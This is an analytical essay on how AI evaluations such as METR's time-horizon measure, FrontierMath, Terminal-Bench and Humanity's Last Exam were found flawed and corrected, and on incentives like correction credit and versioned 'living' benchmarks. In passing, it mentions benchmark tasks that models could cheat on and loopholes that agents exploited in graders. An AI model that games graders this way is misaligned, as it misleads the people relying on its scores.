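METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, was a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes for models such as OpenAI's o3. Forecasters use this trend to estimate when AI systems will be able to do weeks of work unaided.

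To find a model's horizon, METR gives it about 230 tasks that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, where the chance of success on a task of length *t* is σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)). The horizon *h* is the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR fitted this curve incorrectly. It later explained that its software used the *h* and β that maximised 10 × (fit to the data) − β², when it should have maximised the fit alone. Statisticians often include a penalty like β² to discourage extreme values, a practice called regularization. Here the penalty favoured small values of β, so every curve came out slightly too shallow.

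A curve that is too shallow overstates what the strongest models can do. Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is then 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, which is 8 hours if the slope β is 1 but 11.3 hours if β is 0.8. METR has few tasks hard enough to show where the best models' curves fall to 50%, so their estimated horizons depend heavily on the slope. For weak models, the error made the horizons too short.

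METR's account doesn't credit anyone with finding the mistake. METR does publish its analysis code and much of its data, and outsiders examine both closely. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* objects that the graph's 2025 results depended on just 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, a count METR had released. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* refits the data with a different statistical model and argues that METR overstated horizons at 80% success by roughly a factor of ten. Researchers who work at or with METR replied in the comments, and the critic withdrew one claim about METR's method. But that argument was about how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, not about the penalty.

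The penalty had apparently been part of the measure since METR introduced it in March 2025. METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, after publishing results for new models a dozen times.

METR first announced the correction in a dated, one-line entry in the update log of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its results: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." The entry gave no old or new figures, but Alexander Barry explained the correction more fully 17 days later in a note on METR's website, with the formula and a before-and-after comparison for every model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the correction among the organisation's published work for the winter.

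The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* had reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours for the model (confidence interval 6 to 98 hours). METR's corrected figure is 11 hours 59 minutes, about 17% less and well inside the old interval. Horizons at 80% success generally went up. METR had therefore overstated the length of tasks the best models could complete half the time and understated the length they could complete reliably.

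Barry writes that one clear mistake raises suspicion of others, so he also tested METR's remaining assumptions. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out publicly available tasks would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Errors in the estimated task lengths might lower horizons by another large amount, though Barry is very unsure how much. The mistake was thus smaller than several of the remaining uncertainties, and readers learn more from Barry's search than from the correction.

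The correction does not seem to have hurt METR. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee used the lower figure of about 12 hours to revise a forecast from January. She had expected the longest horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, which looked much too conservative even with the lower figure.

METR had repaired other flaws a few weeks earlier without treating the repairs as a separate correction. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks and changed or dropped some old ones, generally because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Since the new set had more than twice as many long tasks and ran on different software, readers cannot tell from the new horizons alone how much the flaws had affected the old estimates.

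### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had a much larger problem with FrontierMath, a set of 350 mathematics questions that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Many contained errors serious enough to invalidate them. According to a blog post by the company Digital Applied (2026), early human reviews had suggested that about one question in 20, or roughly 18 in all, needed correcting, but an AI-assisted review found far more.

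Epoch AI warned users about errors before it had finished checking. On 11 May 2026 it posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, in effect an expression of concern, saying that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, that most of the flags were probably valid, and that new scores would follow a thorough human review. The corrected set appeared a month later. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. The share was 43% in the three easier tiers and 38% in the hardest. The first problems dated from 2024, so some of the errors had stood for well over a year.

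The early reviewers seem to have caught only about one in eight faulty problems. Checking such a problem can take nearly as long as solving it, and few people are qualified to do either.

Epoch AI re-scored a selection of notable models on FrontierMath v2 and kept the first version available for comparison. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* on Backlist, which collects posts about AI.

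Backlist's summary concluded that leading evaluations remain fragile. Digital Applied was more sympathetic, arguing that expert mathematics is hard to verify at scale and that AI had made the audit possible. Another benchmark paper, *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), describes such revisions as "not unusual" and reports its own. After an AI review flagged 16 possible problems in its research-level mathematics questions, the team revised 12 questions and removed 3. They later corrected four more answers, three of which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already got right, so an answer key is now worth rechecking when a strong model disagrees with it.

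OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, so Epoch AI, like the evaluators in the previous section, had a company's reaction to consider. But a correction that raised scores was unlikely to upset OpenAI.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench 2.0, the test of command-line skills, had 89 tasks. Each had received an average of three hours of human review, and the benchmark's creators had also used an AI agent to look for ways to cheat. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 of the tasks still needed repair.

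In 57% of the 28 tasks, the grader didn't match the instructions. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query, and its grader failed any solution that changed even one byte of the database file, a rule missing from the instructions. In 29%, the time, memory or other resources were too tight or unreliable for even a correct solution to pass dependably. In 43%, or 12 tasks, the task had drifted because it relied on software packages or websites that had since changed. Some tasks had more than one fault, but at least 16 had faults other than drift.

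Users found many of these. Within months of release, the benchmark's issue trackers held more than 50 open reports of defects. Z.ai, a Chinese company that makes the GLM models, had published its own repaired version, with corrected instructions for 11 tasks. *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes an audit in which Gabor gave each task's files to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it to rate how well the grader covered the task. The model gave 15 tasks low ratings. Gabor judged two of these to be false alarms and felt unqualified to judge three others. In one task with a real fault, an agent had to recover lost changes to a website, but it could read a folder containing copies of the finished files. Gabor asked for a "Terminal-Bench 2.1" that would simply fix such problems.

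A version with that name did appear. Buchanan and colleagues combined the users' reports with their own AI-assisted audit, which turned up 14 further tasks, and Terminal-Bench's maintainers reviewed each proposed repair before accepting it. Outsiders and maintainers therefore made the correction together. Its quality depended on the human review. Buchanan and colleagues' accuracy figures for the AI imply that it flagged 35 tasks, of which the maintainers repaired 20, and missed 8 others that needed repair. The discussion of the changes is public, and the new version has its own number, so readers can tell its scores from the old ones.

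The team ran 19 agents on both versions. On average, an agent that had scored 50% on the old version scored about 54% on the new one, but some gained as many as 12 points. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, climbed three places. The two weakest agents scored lower, partly because most of the repaired tasks were too hard for them anyway and partly because some repairs closed loopholes. Five tasks accounted for 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents had already been solving those five correctly but failing because of the grader.

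The two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. That is near-perfect agreement for broad comparisons, but five of the 19 agents could still have moved three places each. A company choosing between two closely ranked agents could have picked the wrong one.

Readers of Gabor's post mostly welcomed the idea of repairs, but one who maintains benchmarks for a living said that Gabor had underestimated the difficulty. Rerunning old models is slow, companies withdraw some of them, and a test that keeps changing becomes much less useful as a fixed point of comparison. Buchanan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing their 19 agents on both versions. They also report that Terminal-Bench has built the audit into its routine review of tasks.

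### Humanity's Last Exam

More than 1,000 specialists contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions that was released in January 2025 and offered contributors $500,000 in prizes. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, tested its own system on the biology and chemistry questions and noticed that some official answers looked wrong. It found that 29% of the answers in those subjects conflicted with published research.

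The exam's authors responded with their own check. By September 2025, about eight months after the release, they had revised their paper to report an error rate of 18%. Both figures could be right, because an answer can conflict with one published study and still be correct. If both are accurate and cover the same questions, about three in five of the conflicts were real errors.

Even at the lower figure, with 18% of the answers wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 82%, and one that scores higher must be matching some of the wrong answers. Publishing an error rate helps readers judge how far to trust a score, but it does not correct the answer key. Another team later revised 1,143 of the exam's 2,500 questions and marked 689 more as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions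 that had contained errors.

Criticism stuck to Humanity's Last Exam more than to the other benchmarks. The professional maintainer who replied to Gabor defended fixed test sets but called this one far worse than most benchmarks on the list because nobody had properly checked the answers. That is one person's opinion, but it fits the order of events. Outsiders announced the problem first, and the authors then published a lower error rate. Epoch AI admitted to a higher error rate and got a milder reception, perhaps because it had announced the problem itself.

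### Safety tests

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) give an unusually frank account of their own mistakes in *Auditing the Audit*. They set out to check five safety benchmarks by editing the questions. A good test of truthfulness, for example, should give a different result when an edit reverses what is true, and the same result when an edit changes only the formatting. They ran 200 items from each benchmark on two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Before they could draw any conclusions about the benchmarks, they found many bugs in their own software.

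One bug reversed the meaning of scores on CrowS-Pairs. This benchmark measures social bias by showing a model two similar sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype more strongly, and recording which one the model assigns a higher probability. The software had marked the more stereotyped sentence as the right answer, so Mistral-7B's score of 0.99 looked like near-perfect fairness but meant that it had chosen the stereotype almost every time.

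Two other flaws affected TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The software listed the correct options first, so a model with a slight preference for early options gained an unfair advantage, and Qwen-2.5-7B got a perfect score in one run. In another version, the scoring program could find an answer in only 44% of the model's replies and counted the rest as wrong.

The team introduced its most instructive bug while fixing an earlier fault. It changed how it scored ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise hateful text, so that the code looked for the words "toxic" and "non-toxic" among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was among them, so the code fell back on a default answer. Edits to the formatting then appeared to have no effect, which is what the team hoped to see from a good benchmark. The team discovered the bug only when it inspected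 the probabilities behind the scores.

Fixing the software changed the verdict in seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. Li, Fan and Zhuang withdrew the old numbers, listed three problems they had not fixed, and declined to issue a verdict on any of the benchmarks. They recommend publishing a similar log with every audit that records, for each bug, what readers would have seen and believed, how someone found it, and how much the result changed.

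These were mistakes in the audit, not in TruthfulQA or CrowS-Pairs. The team also found them before publication, when the bugs had not misled any readers and admitting to them gave the team something to publish. None of this is true for someone who finds a reversed answer key two years after a benchmark comes out. The case shows how easily a safety result can go wrong, but it is little evidence of what authors do once other people are relying on the result.

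Corrections to published safety evaluations can be much less complete. For example, VLA-Arena's maintainers fixed its grader but left most of the old scores unchanged. Anthropic's change log for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a company can correct its system card properly, but these were small changes to capability scores. They don't show what a company would do if it found that it had understated a model's ability to help make a weapon.

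### What the correctors have in common

Several of these teams had people whose job included maintaining the test. METR and Epoch AI employ staff to measure AI systems. Buchanan and colleagues had research grants, including one from the data company Snorkel AI specifically for open benchmarks, and support from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Correcting also gave the teams something to show for their work, such as a research note, a new version or a paper. In the previous section's model, the benefit *B* was well above zero, and someone else paid part of the cost *C*.

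They were also still using their tests. A mistake in METR's curve would have distorted every new result METR published, so it had a practical reason to fix the mistake that the developer of an abandoned benchmark does not. A regularly updated page also gives authors an obvious place to post a notice. But VLA-Arena had a leaderboard too, and the old scores stayed on it, so a public ranking seems to help only if someone is responsible for keeping it correct.

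Outside scrutiny mattered a great deal in correcting Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, but the FrontierMath correction was possible without much of it. Only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 remaining problems are public, so outsiders could have found few of the errors. By the previous section's reasoning, this secrecy should have made a correction less likely. Epoch AI still looked for errors, and published an error estimate eight times as high as the earlier one.

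AI has made it much easier to find mistakes in evaluations. The audits of FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench both used it, and Gabor notes that Claude Opus 4.5, which found the faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0, did not exist when the benchmark was being built. This may explain why so many of these corrections date from 2026. If so, correction rates were low in earlier years partly because finding the mistakes took too much work.

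It probably also helped that the main conclusions survived. The order of models hardly changed on FrontierMath or Terminal-Bench, and METR's new figures stayed within its old margins of error. Admitting a mistake is easier when the author can add that the main conclusions still hold. The one team here whose verdicts mostly changed had not yet published them. None of these cases shows what an author would do if a correction would overturn a well-known result.

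These shared features might not be what led the teams to correct their work. An author who finds a mistake and says nothing leaves no public record, so the known cases will mostly involve people who spoke up. There may be many well-staffed evaluators with busy leaderboards who know of mistakes they haven't disclosed. Gabor's impression is that researchers often fix a few problems early and then leave a benchmark "to rot". The study of known flaws proposed earlier could test whether paid staff make a difference, if it covered evaluations with and without them.

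AI companies' incentives are another reason to doubt that safety tests would be corrected as readily. Most errors in these capability benchmarks made models look worse than they were, which gives companies a motive to report them. Z.ai found that repairing Terminal-Bench's test environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 5.5 points, and Z.ai's own models could gain in the same way. A bug in a safety test that hides harmful answers makes every tested model look safer than it is. Developers would have good reason to complain about a grader that called harmless answers dangerous, but much less reason to report one that missed dangerous answers.

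## Would credit for corrections change what authors do?

METR and the team that repaired Terminal-Bench got publications out of their corrections, but few authors who correct an evaluation can expect to. A scientist in Times Higher Education's *How likely are academics to confess to errors in research* complains that "there is no reward for being honest about one's results". Correction credit would give authors a career or financial benefit for publicly correcting their own work. No study seems to have measured whether such credit makes corrections more common, so the case for it rests on reasoning and a few individual stories.

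### Corrections that count as publications

The simplest way to reward academics is to add to their list of publications. In 2016 Daniele Fanelli proposed in *Nature* that scientists treat a self-retraction as a legitimate publication and as evidence of integrity. Retraction Watch quotes him as expecting self-retractions from prestigious journals to be worth more, because their authors had sacrificed more.

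He later suggested a longer form called a "withdrawal". In Retraction Watch's *The retraction process needs work* (2018), he describes it as a peer-reviewed article in which authors explain in depth why their paper, and perhaps others, can no longer be trusted. Authors would get a new publication to replace the one they lose. This could suit AI evaluations well, since an account of how one grader failed would help people who build similar graders. But conferences would have to accept papers whose main finding is that an earlier paper was wrong.

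Some journals, including *JAMA*, instead let authors replace a retracted paper with a corrected version, so they keep the publication. This is called retraction with republication. If the journal also keeps the paper's DOI (the permanent identifier that citations point to), the authors presumably keep their citations too. However, *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* warns that databases often record a paper's status poorly when the original and the replacement share a DOI. Benchmark authors face a similar choice. If the repaired version has its own citation, readers can tell which version a later study used, but the authors' citations are split between the two versions.

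Hiring committees and funders could also count a well-documented correction in an applicant's favour. That would be worth far more to a young researcher than a prize. But a committee usually can't tell whether an applicant with no corrections made no mistakes or hid them.

### The Ctrl-Z Award

In spring 2026 the Center for Scientific Integrity, the nonprofit behind Retraction Watch, launched the Ctrl-Z Award for scientists who find a substantial error in their own published work and take steps to correct it. Each winning person or team receives $2,500. One category is for graduate students and people within five years of their PhD, and the other is for more senior researchers. According to Retraction Watch's *The Ctrl-Z Award*, nobody can nominate themselves, and nominees must consent. Staff of "research-focused companies" are eligible, which presumably includes people who test models at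 AI companies.

The Center for Scientific Integrity (2026) announced the first winners in August. The junior winner, Alyssa Smith, had made an error much like those in AI evaluations. Six months after publishing a study of attention on social media, she noticed a small mathematical mistake, and while correcting it she found a fatal error in her data-collection code. A new analysis supported the original findings, but the changes were so extensive that the paper had to be retracted. Smith was then in the last year of her PhD and applying for jobs. She is now an assistant professor. When she won the award, the new version was still under review, so the retracted paper had not yet been replaced. Retracting and replacing it at the same time would have avoided that gap.

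The senior winner, Kate Laskowski, retracted three papers after learning of suspicious duplicate values in a collaborator's data. According to the Center, the collaborator had fabricated the data, so the prize also rewards people who correct problems someone else caused. Her university, UC Davis, publicised the award in *Kate Laskowski Receives Inaugural Ctrl-Z Award for Scientific Integrity*, a small sign that an employer values such honesty. The judges also commended Pamela Ronald, a plant scientist who reported more than a decade ago that a mislabelled bacterial strain had undermined two of her influential papers.

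All three acted before the prize existed, so their cases are not evidence that it changes anyone's behaviour. The money is also a weak incentive. If 1,000 eligible researchers correct an error in a year and two of them win, the prize is worth an average of $5 per researcher.

Publicity may matter more. Smith said that her first instinct was to let as few people as possible know about her mistake. She had often wished she could talk to someone who had retracted their own paper, and she hopes to be that person for others. Ivan Oransky, who directs the Center for Scientific Integrity, says in its *Announcing ‘The Ctrl-Z Award’ to honor researchers who correct the scientific record* that researchers who correct their own work typically keep their reputations. A frightened author who reads Smith's story might start to believe him. The award's next round opens in spring 2027.

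### New names for corrections

Readers have some reason to be suspicious of a retracted paper, because about two-thirds of retractions result from misconduct, according to American Scientist. An honest author who retracts a paper therefore comes under suspicion because of other people's fraud. Two groups have proposed opposite ways to prevent this.

In *Minor, substantial or wholesale amendments* (2017), Barbour, Bloom and colleagues propose that journals call every change to a published paper an "amendment" and grade it by size. They compare this to a product recall, where a company announces the danger first and explains the cause later. Editors could then warn readers without waiting years for a misconduct investigation.

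Fanelli, John Ioannidis and Steven Goodman want more labels for amendments to published papers. They think journals' current practices give authors and editors too little incentive to correct errors, according to *A new taxonomy of retractions and corrections* (2018), a summary by EASE, an association of science editors. Their scheme has 13 types of amendment, distinguished by what the problem is, how much it matters, who caused it and who reported it.

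| Problem | Barbour and colleagues | Fanelli, Ioannidis and Goodman |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure, same conclusions | Substantial amendment | Correction |
| Fatal mistake that the authors report first | Wholesale amendment | Self-retraction, or a longer withdrawal |
| Fatal mistake by the publisher | Wholesale amendment | Cancellation |
| Fraud | Wholesale amendment | Retraction |

Fanelli's group also has a label, "retired", for guidance that is out of date and cannot be updated. The label would suit a benchmark that has drifted.

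A neutral name alone would probably not protect honest authors for long. If "wholesale amendment" covers the same papers as "retraction" does now, two-thirds of wholesale amendments will still involve misconduct, and readers will learn to distrust the new term.

A separate label for self-retractions should work better, but it would hurt some honest authors. Suppose that 67 of 100 retractions involve misconduct, that in 16 of the other 33 the authors came forward before anyone else noticed a problem, and that 2 of the 67 cheats get the label by passing off their fraud as an honest mistake. Only 2 of the 18 self-retractions (11%) involve misconduct, but 79% of the remaining 82 retractions do. Authors whose honest mistakes were first noticed by someone else would therefore look worse than they do today. Even Laskowski would not qualify for the better label, because someone else alerted her to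 the duplicate values.

The sharpest attack on the neutral term came from a 2017 For Better Science blog post, *COPE, the publishers' Trojan horse, calls to abolish retractions*. It argues that retraction is science's only punishment for misconduct, and that under a milder label scientists could keep citing faked papers and using them to apply for jobs and grants. It also points out that journals can already warn readers with an expression of concern.

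Barbour and colleagues reply that punishment is a matter for universities, and that editors often never learn why a paper went wrong. In Retraction Watch's *Problematic papers* (2017), they add that journals should later attach any finding of misconduct to the amended article. But Liz Wager, a former chair of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), pointed out in a comment on the proposal that universities often don't disclose such findings. In those cases, readers might never learn why the paper went wrong.

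Neither scheme has become standard. COPE's latest guidelines, which Retraction Watch describes, still use the word "retract". Rohrer and colleagues suggest calling retractions that authors initiate "voluntary withdrawal". Tim Kersjes, who works on research integrity at Springer Nature, would keep the old word and end "retraction shaming". *Retraction Taxonomy v2.0* (McIntosh, Hudson Vitale and Weber-Boer, 2025) sorts retractions by reason, with separate categories for flawed research and author integrity.

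For AI benchmarks, knowing the size of a change is probably more useful to readers than knowing who was to blame. The "bug fix" label on VLA-Arena's new grader was neutral about blame, but a rule requiring the maintainers to classify the repair by its effect on scores would have alerted users.

### How much credit would be enough?

The earlier model assigned 10 units to the repair, 2 to lost reputation and 20 to exposure. With those figures, a selfish author corrects a flaw only when the credit is worth more than 12 − 20*p*, where *p* is the chance of exposure. Renaming could remove at most the 2 units of lost reputation.

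| Chance of exposure | Credit needed now | Credit needed after a perfect renaming |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 9 |
| 10% | 10 | 8 |
| 30% | 6 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 |

At a 10% chance of exposure, the credit has to be worth as much as all the work of the repair, and an extra line on a CV may well be worth less. Renaming makes a bigger difference to anxious authors. Someone who expects to lose 10 units of reputation needs 18 units of credit at the same chance of exposure, but would need only 8 if a new name removed the fear.

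Much less credit could be enough to discourage silent edits. Suppose an author is still using a benchmark and has already decided to repair its grader. Announcing the repair would then lose the author only the 2 units of reputation, so credit worth 3 units makes the announcement worthwhile even if nobody would have noticed a silent edit. Modest credit is therefore more likely to persuade authors to disclose repairs they are already making than to fix flaws they would otherwise ignore.

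### Could authors profit from their own mistakes?

Rewarding corrections might make authors less careful. In the model, an author who corrects a mistake loses 12 units in repair work and reputation, so credit above 12 units would leave the author better off for having made the mistake. At a 10% chance of exposure, credit between 10 and 12 units would persuade the author to correct a mistake but still leave them worse off than if they had avoided it. They would have slightly less reason to be careful, though, because credit of 11 units lowers the expected loss from a mistake from 2 units to 1.

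This safe range is 20*p* wide, so it shrinks as exposure becomes less likely. When there is no chance of exposure, any credit large enough to persuade a selfish author to correct a mistake also leaves that author better off for having made it. Large rewards are therefore riskiest for secret tests that nobody else can check.

An author would have to repeat the trick to gain much from it. Fanelli argues that someone who kept retracting their own papers would arouse suspicion and become known as unreliable. Funders could also limit how often they reward the same person, or base the reward on the quality of the correction, for example on whether the author re-scored old results and told the people who had used them.

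A recent case shows a different risk, that people will praise a correction before anyone has checked it. Retraction Watch's *A college student had to retract her paper* (2026) described a Princeton student who retracted a paper based on her high-school project about breaking down plastic with an electron beam. The retraction notice cited problems with the beam's calibration and the distribution of gold particles in the plastic. The journal's editor praised her honesty, and the article mentioned the Ctrl-Z Award, though she did not win it.

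Commenters on PubPeer then questioned whether the experiment had taken place. Four days after the first article, Retraction Watch's *Princeton student says she did not conduct the experiments* (2026) reported that she admitted it had not. She said the paper described a proposed procedure with calculated results, and that she regretted not making this clear.

In his 2018 interview, Fanelli had expected disguised misconduct to be rare because most fabricators act alone and would have to deceive their co-authors or persuade them to join in. A single-author paper like the student's lacks that safeguard. He also noted that a self-retracted paper remains open to inspection, so a journal can change the label if misconduct comes to light. Readers did inspect the student's paper, apparently prompted by publicity about the retraction.

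Whoever gives credit should therefore check the author's account first. This is often easier for an AI evaluation than for a laboratory experiment, because a reviewer can run the old and new graders on the same saved responses and see whether the bug explains the change in scores.

### Authors who work for companies

Academic credit matters less to people in industry, including most of the developers Li and colleagues interviewed, because their employers decide their pay and promotion. A system card is a company document, so an employee who finds a mistake in one may get no public credit and may need permission to mention it.

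Employers could give the credit themselves, as METR did when it put Alexander Barry's name on the note explaining its mistake. An AI company could count corrections in its performance reviews. But unlike METR, an AI company sells the models it tests, so if it has understated a model's danger, it has a commercial reason to keep quiet. A bonus for the employee who found the mistake would not remove that reason.

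### How to test the idea

Fanelli hoped that a few journals would try his categories as an experiment and share the results. A conference that publishes AI benchmarks could run a stronger test. It could identify authors who have confirmed a flaw in their benchmark, offer a random half of them the chance to publish a short, peer-reviewed correction paper, and count the public corrections in both groups a year later.

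If the offer raised the correction rate from 40% to 60%, the conference would need about 200 authors to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a rise from 40% to 50%, it would need nearly 800, which may be more than one conference could find. The conference should also compare the code before and after to count silent edits, since a modest reward seems most likely to change those.

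## Would continually updated papers and benchmarks make correction routine?

Corrections are an ordinary part of a living paper because the authors plan from the start to revise their work, whereas correction credit treats each correction as a special act that deserves a reward. Each version of a living paper has a date and a permanent address, a log records the changes, and anyone citing the paper must say which version they used.

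If the hypothetical report on 1,000 harmful requests were a continually updated paper, a dated version 2 would contain the corrected figures, and the change log would record that the comparison with the rival model had reversed. Version 1 would stay online at its own address, so readers who saw it cited in a later paper would know that its figures predated the correction.

Continually updated papers and benchmarks give authors somewhere to put a correction, which a quarter of the scientists who had stayed silent in the loss-of-confidence survey said they lacked. Adding an entry to a change log may also feel less shameful than publishing a notice of error. But someone still has to find the mistake and fix it.

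### Journals and archives that publish versions

The physicist Bernard Schutz launched the journal *Living Reviews in Relativity* in 1998 so that experts could keep long review articles current. Frankel (2025) reports in *Living Reviews* that the journal's board struggled to decide whether an updated article was still the same article, and settled on treating each update as a new article and keeping the old one online. Living Reviews' *Update Guidelines*, an older set of rules, makes an exception for small changes. A major update goes through full peer review and gets a new publication number, but an article with a corrected equation keeps its old number. A citation that gives only the number therefore doesn't show whether the citing author read the original equation or the corrected one.

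Other journals label every version. F1000Research puts the version number and the reviewers' verdicts right after an article's title, as its *Living Evidence* collection shows, and opens each revised article with a list of amendments. When Khamis, Kahale and colleagues (2019) revised their protocol, *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews*, they listed "no major differences" and described one clarification. The biology journal eLife posts public notices of new versions, including one in *Browse annotations* for a paper with display errors in two figures.

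Archives vary more. arXiv keeps a paper's versions but has no reliable log of what changed, because authors hardly have to explain a change. The ACL Anthology, the computational linguistics archive, requires authors to supply a short summary of each revision, which it publishes (*Requesting Corrections*). However, the complete conference volumes still contain only the original papers, and the archive cannot control which version search engines show. The summary also "need not be too detailed". One of the archive's example summaries mentions a new footnote "clarifying the baseline calculation", which does not show whether any result changed.

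The online machine-learning journal Distill made its articles' histories unusually visible by giving each article its own repository, where readers could follow the peer review and see how the text had changed since publication (Distill, 2018). Readers could also report problems. If the author did not deal with a significant one, Distill's rules allowed it to be noted in the article's margin, whereas most authors can ignore a criticism without their readers hearing of it.

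### Do living publications stay alive?

Medicine offers the best evidence on whether authors keep such publications up to date. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, and a living systematic review keeps adding new ones. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, produced 25 living reviews on COVID-19. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) found that by June 2023 authors had never updated 13 of them, had updated eight once and had updated four more than once. Authors planned to update six of the reviews every four to six months, but kept to that schedule for only one. Nine of the 25 first appeared in 2022 or 2023, though, so some had had little time for an update.

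The team also checked 16 reviews against a list of clinical trials and found that the reviews had accounted for 118 of the relevant trials and left out 119. Authors said in interviews that their conclusions still held, and they may have been right. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, which covers ordinary Cochrane reviews from 2010, found a changed conclusion in only eight of 204 updates with a pooled main result. But six of the 12 living COVID-19 reviews that were updated reported changed conclusions, so the authors' assurance is less reliable than it sounds.

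The "living" label seems to have made a modest difference. Authors had updated 48% of the living reviews, compared with 43% of the ordinary reviews from 2010 by June 2017. Authors had at most about three years to update the living reviews and about seven to update the ordinary ones, but the living reviews covered a pandemic, when new trials appeared constantly.

Living reviews often stop being updated without notice. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) covers 76 of them, with a median of two versions. The typical interval between updates was only 12% longer than planned. But eight of the 19 reviews that had a planned interval and at least one update had gone more than three times that interval without a new version. None of the 76 had a retirement notice.

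The six authors whom De Silva and colleagues interviewed blamed lost funding, the return of their normal work, and the effort of sorting through new studies. Cochrane also became slower at editing. It published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later. One author thought her review needed no more updates but had no way to show this, so "nobody knows what we are thinking". Readers of a benchmark that hasn't been updated likewise can't tell whether it is sound or abandoned.

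Some teams did keep updating their reviews. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes a review with monthly searches and three full updates in two years. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pan American Health Organization review of COVID-19 treatments that went through 48 updates and grew from 44 studies to 924 trials. It also cites an evaluation of pilot reviews in which authors' workloads ranged from five minutes to 32 hours a month, so some living reviews are far easier to sustain than others.

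Physicists revise their reviews more slowly. Hyperspace's *Living Reviews in Relativity* (2024) announced two major updates, which replaced editions from 2014 and 2018. One of the journal's editors told Frankel that some articles on great topics have "not been updated in forever", and that keeping them current is incredibly challenging. Yet the biochemist who brought the idea to *Chemical Reviews* guessed that an update might take 5% of the work of a new review. Even updates that take fairly little work can go undone for years if nobody is required to make them.

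These records mostly concern drift, because the authors were supposed to add new evidence, and none of the studies counted known errors. Authors may correct errors more reliably than they add evidence, since correcting a wrong figure takes less work than searching for new trials. But a team that has stopped looking at its review is unlikely to notice new trials or errors.

Distill stopped accepting papers in July 2021. Distill (2021) attributed this to burnout among its volunteer editors, who had often spent 50 hours or more improving an early article. It did not cite the journal's public histories as a problem, so the closure is no argument against them. The editors had also stopped believing the journal's founding idea, that a proper venue would win academic recognition for unusual kinds of publication. They now thought that conservative institutions took no more notice of such work when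 it appeared in a journal. This suggests that a special venue for correction papers might not bring their authors credit.

### Benchmarks as software

Software developers have long released their work in numbered versions. Users report faults in a public issue tracker, and maintainers fix them in a new version and publish a deprecation notice before ending support. Several recent benchmarks have adopted parts of this system.

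*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer. Each release has a manifest, a file that identifies the exact tasks, websites, code and system images used. A correction produces a new manifest and leaves the old release unchanged. The developers warn against comparing results across releases. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which tests tools for detecting malicious add-ons to AI agents, similarly requires a new release to correct a label and keeps the data behind the original paper frozen.

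However, copying software's version numbering too closely can mislead users. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes the scheme for a benchmark of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. The first part of the version number changes when old code stops working, the second when the maintainers add tasks, and the third when they fix bugs or update the documentation. Under this scheme, repairing a grader could change every score but only the last part of the version number. VLA-Arena's "non-breaking" bug fix caused this confusion. The scheme suits programmers, who need to know whether their code will still run, but people who rely on a safety test need to know whether its scores have changed. Changing the first number whenever a repair could alter a published score would be safer.

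Benchmarks also need a way to be retired. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) advises developers to plan for retirement when they create a benchmark, to show the version beside its name wherever it appears, and to give each version its own DOI. *DeepFact* (2026), about a benchmark for checking the factual accuracy of AI research reports, suggests stopping when the audit budget runs out, when accuracy on a hidden set of checked answers stabilises, or on a date set in advance. Until then, a status label would help. In 2016 Cochrane proposed labelling each review "No update planned", "Up to date" or "Update pending", but never put the scheme into practice. A benchmark's maintainers could add the same labels to its front page in a few minutes.

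These are mostly new rules that developers have set for themselves, and nobody seems to have checked whether developers follow them. Most of Cochrane's living reviews had stated rules for updating too. Some kinds of updating also don't repair mistakes. Buchanan and colleagues point out that refreshing a benchmark with new questions ensures that models haven't seen them in training, but doesn't fix tasks that break after release.

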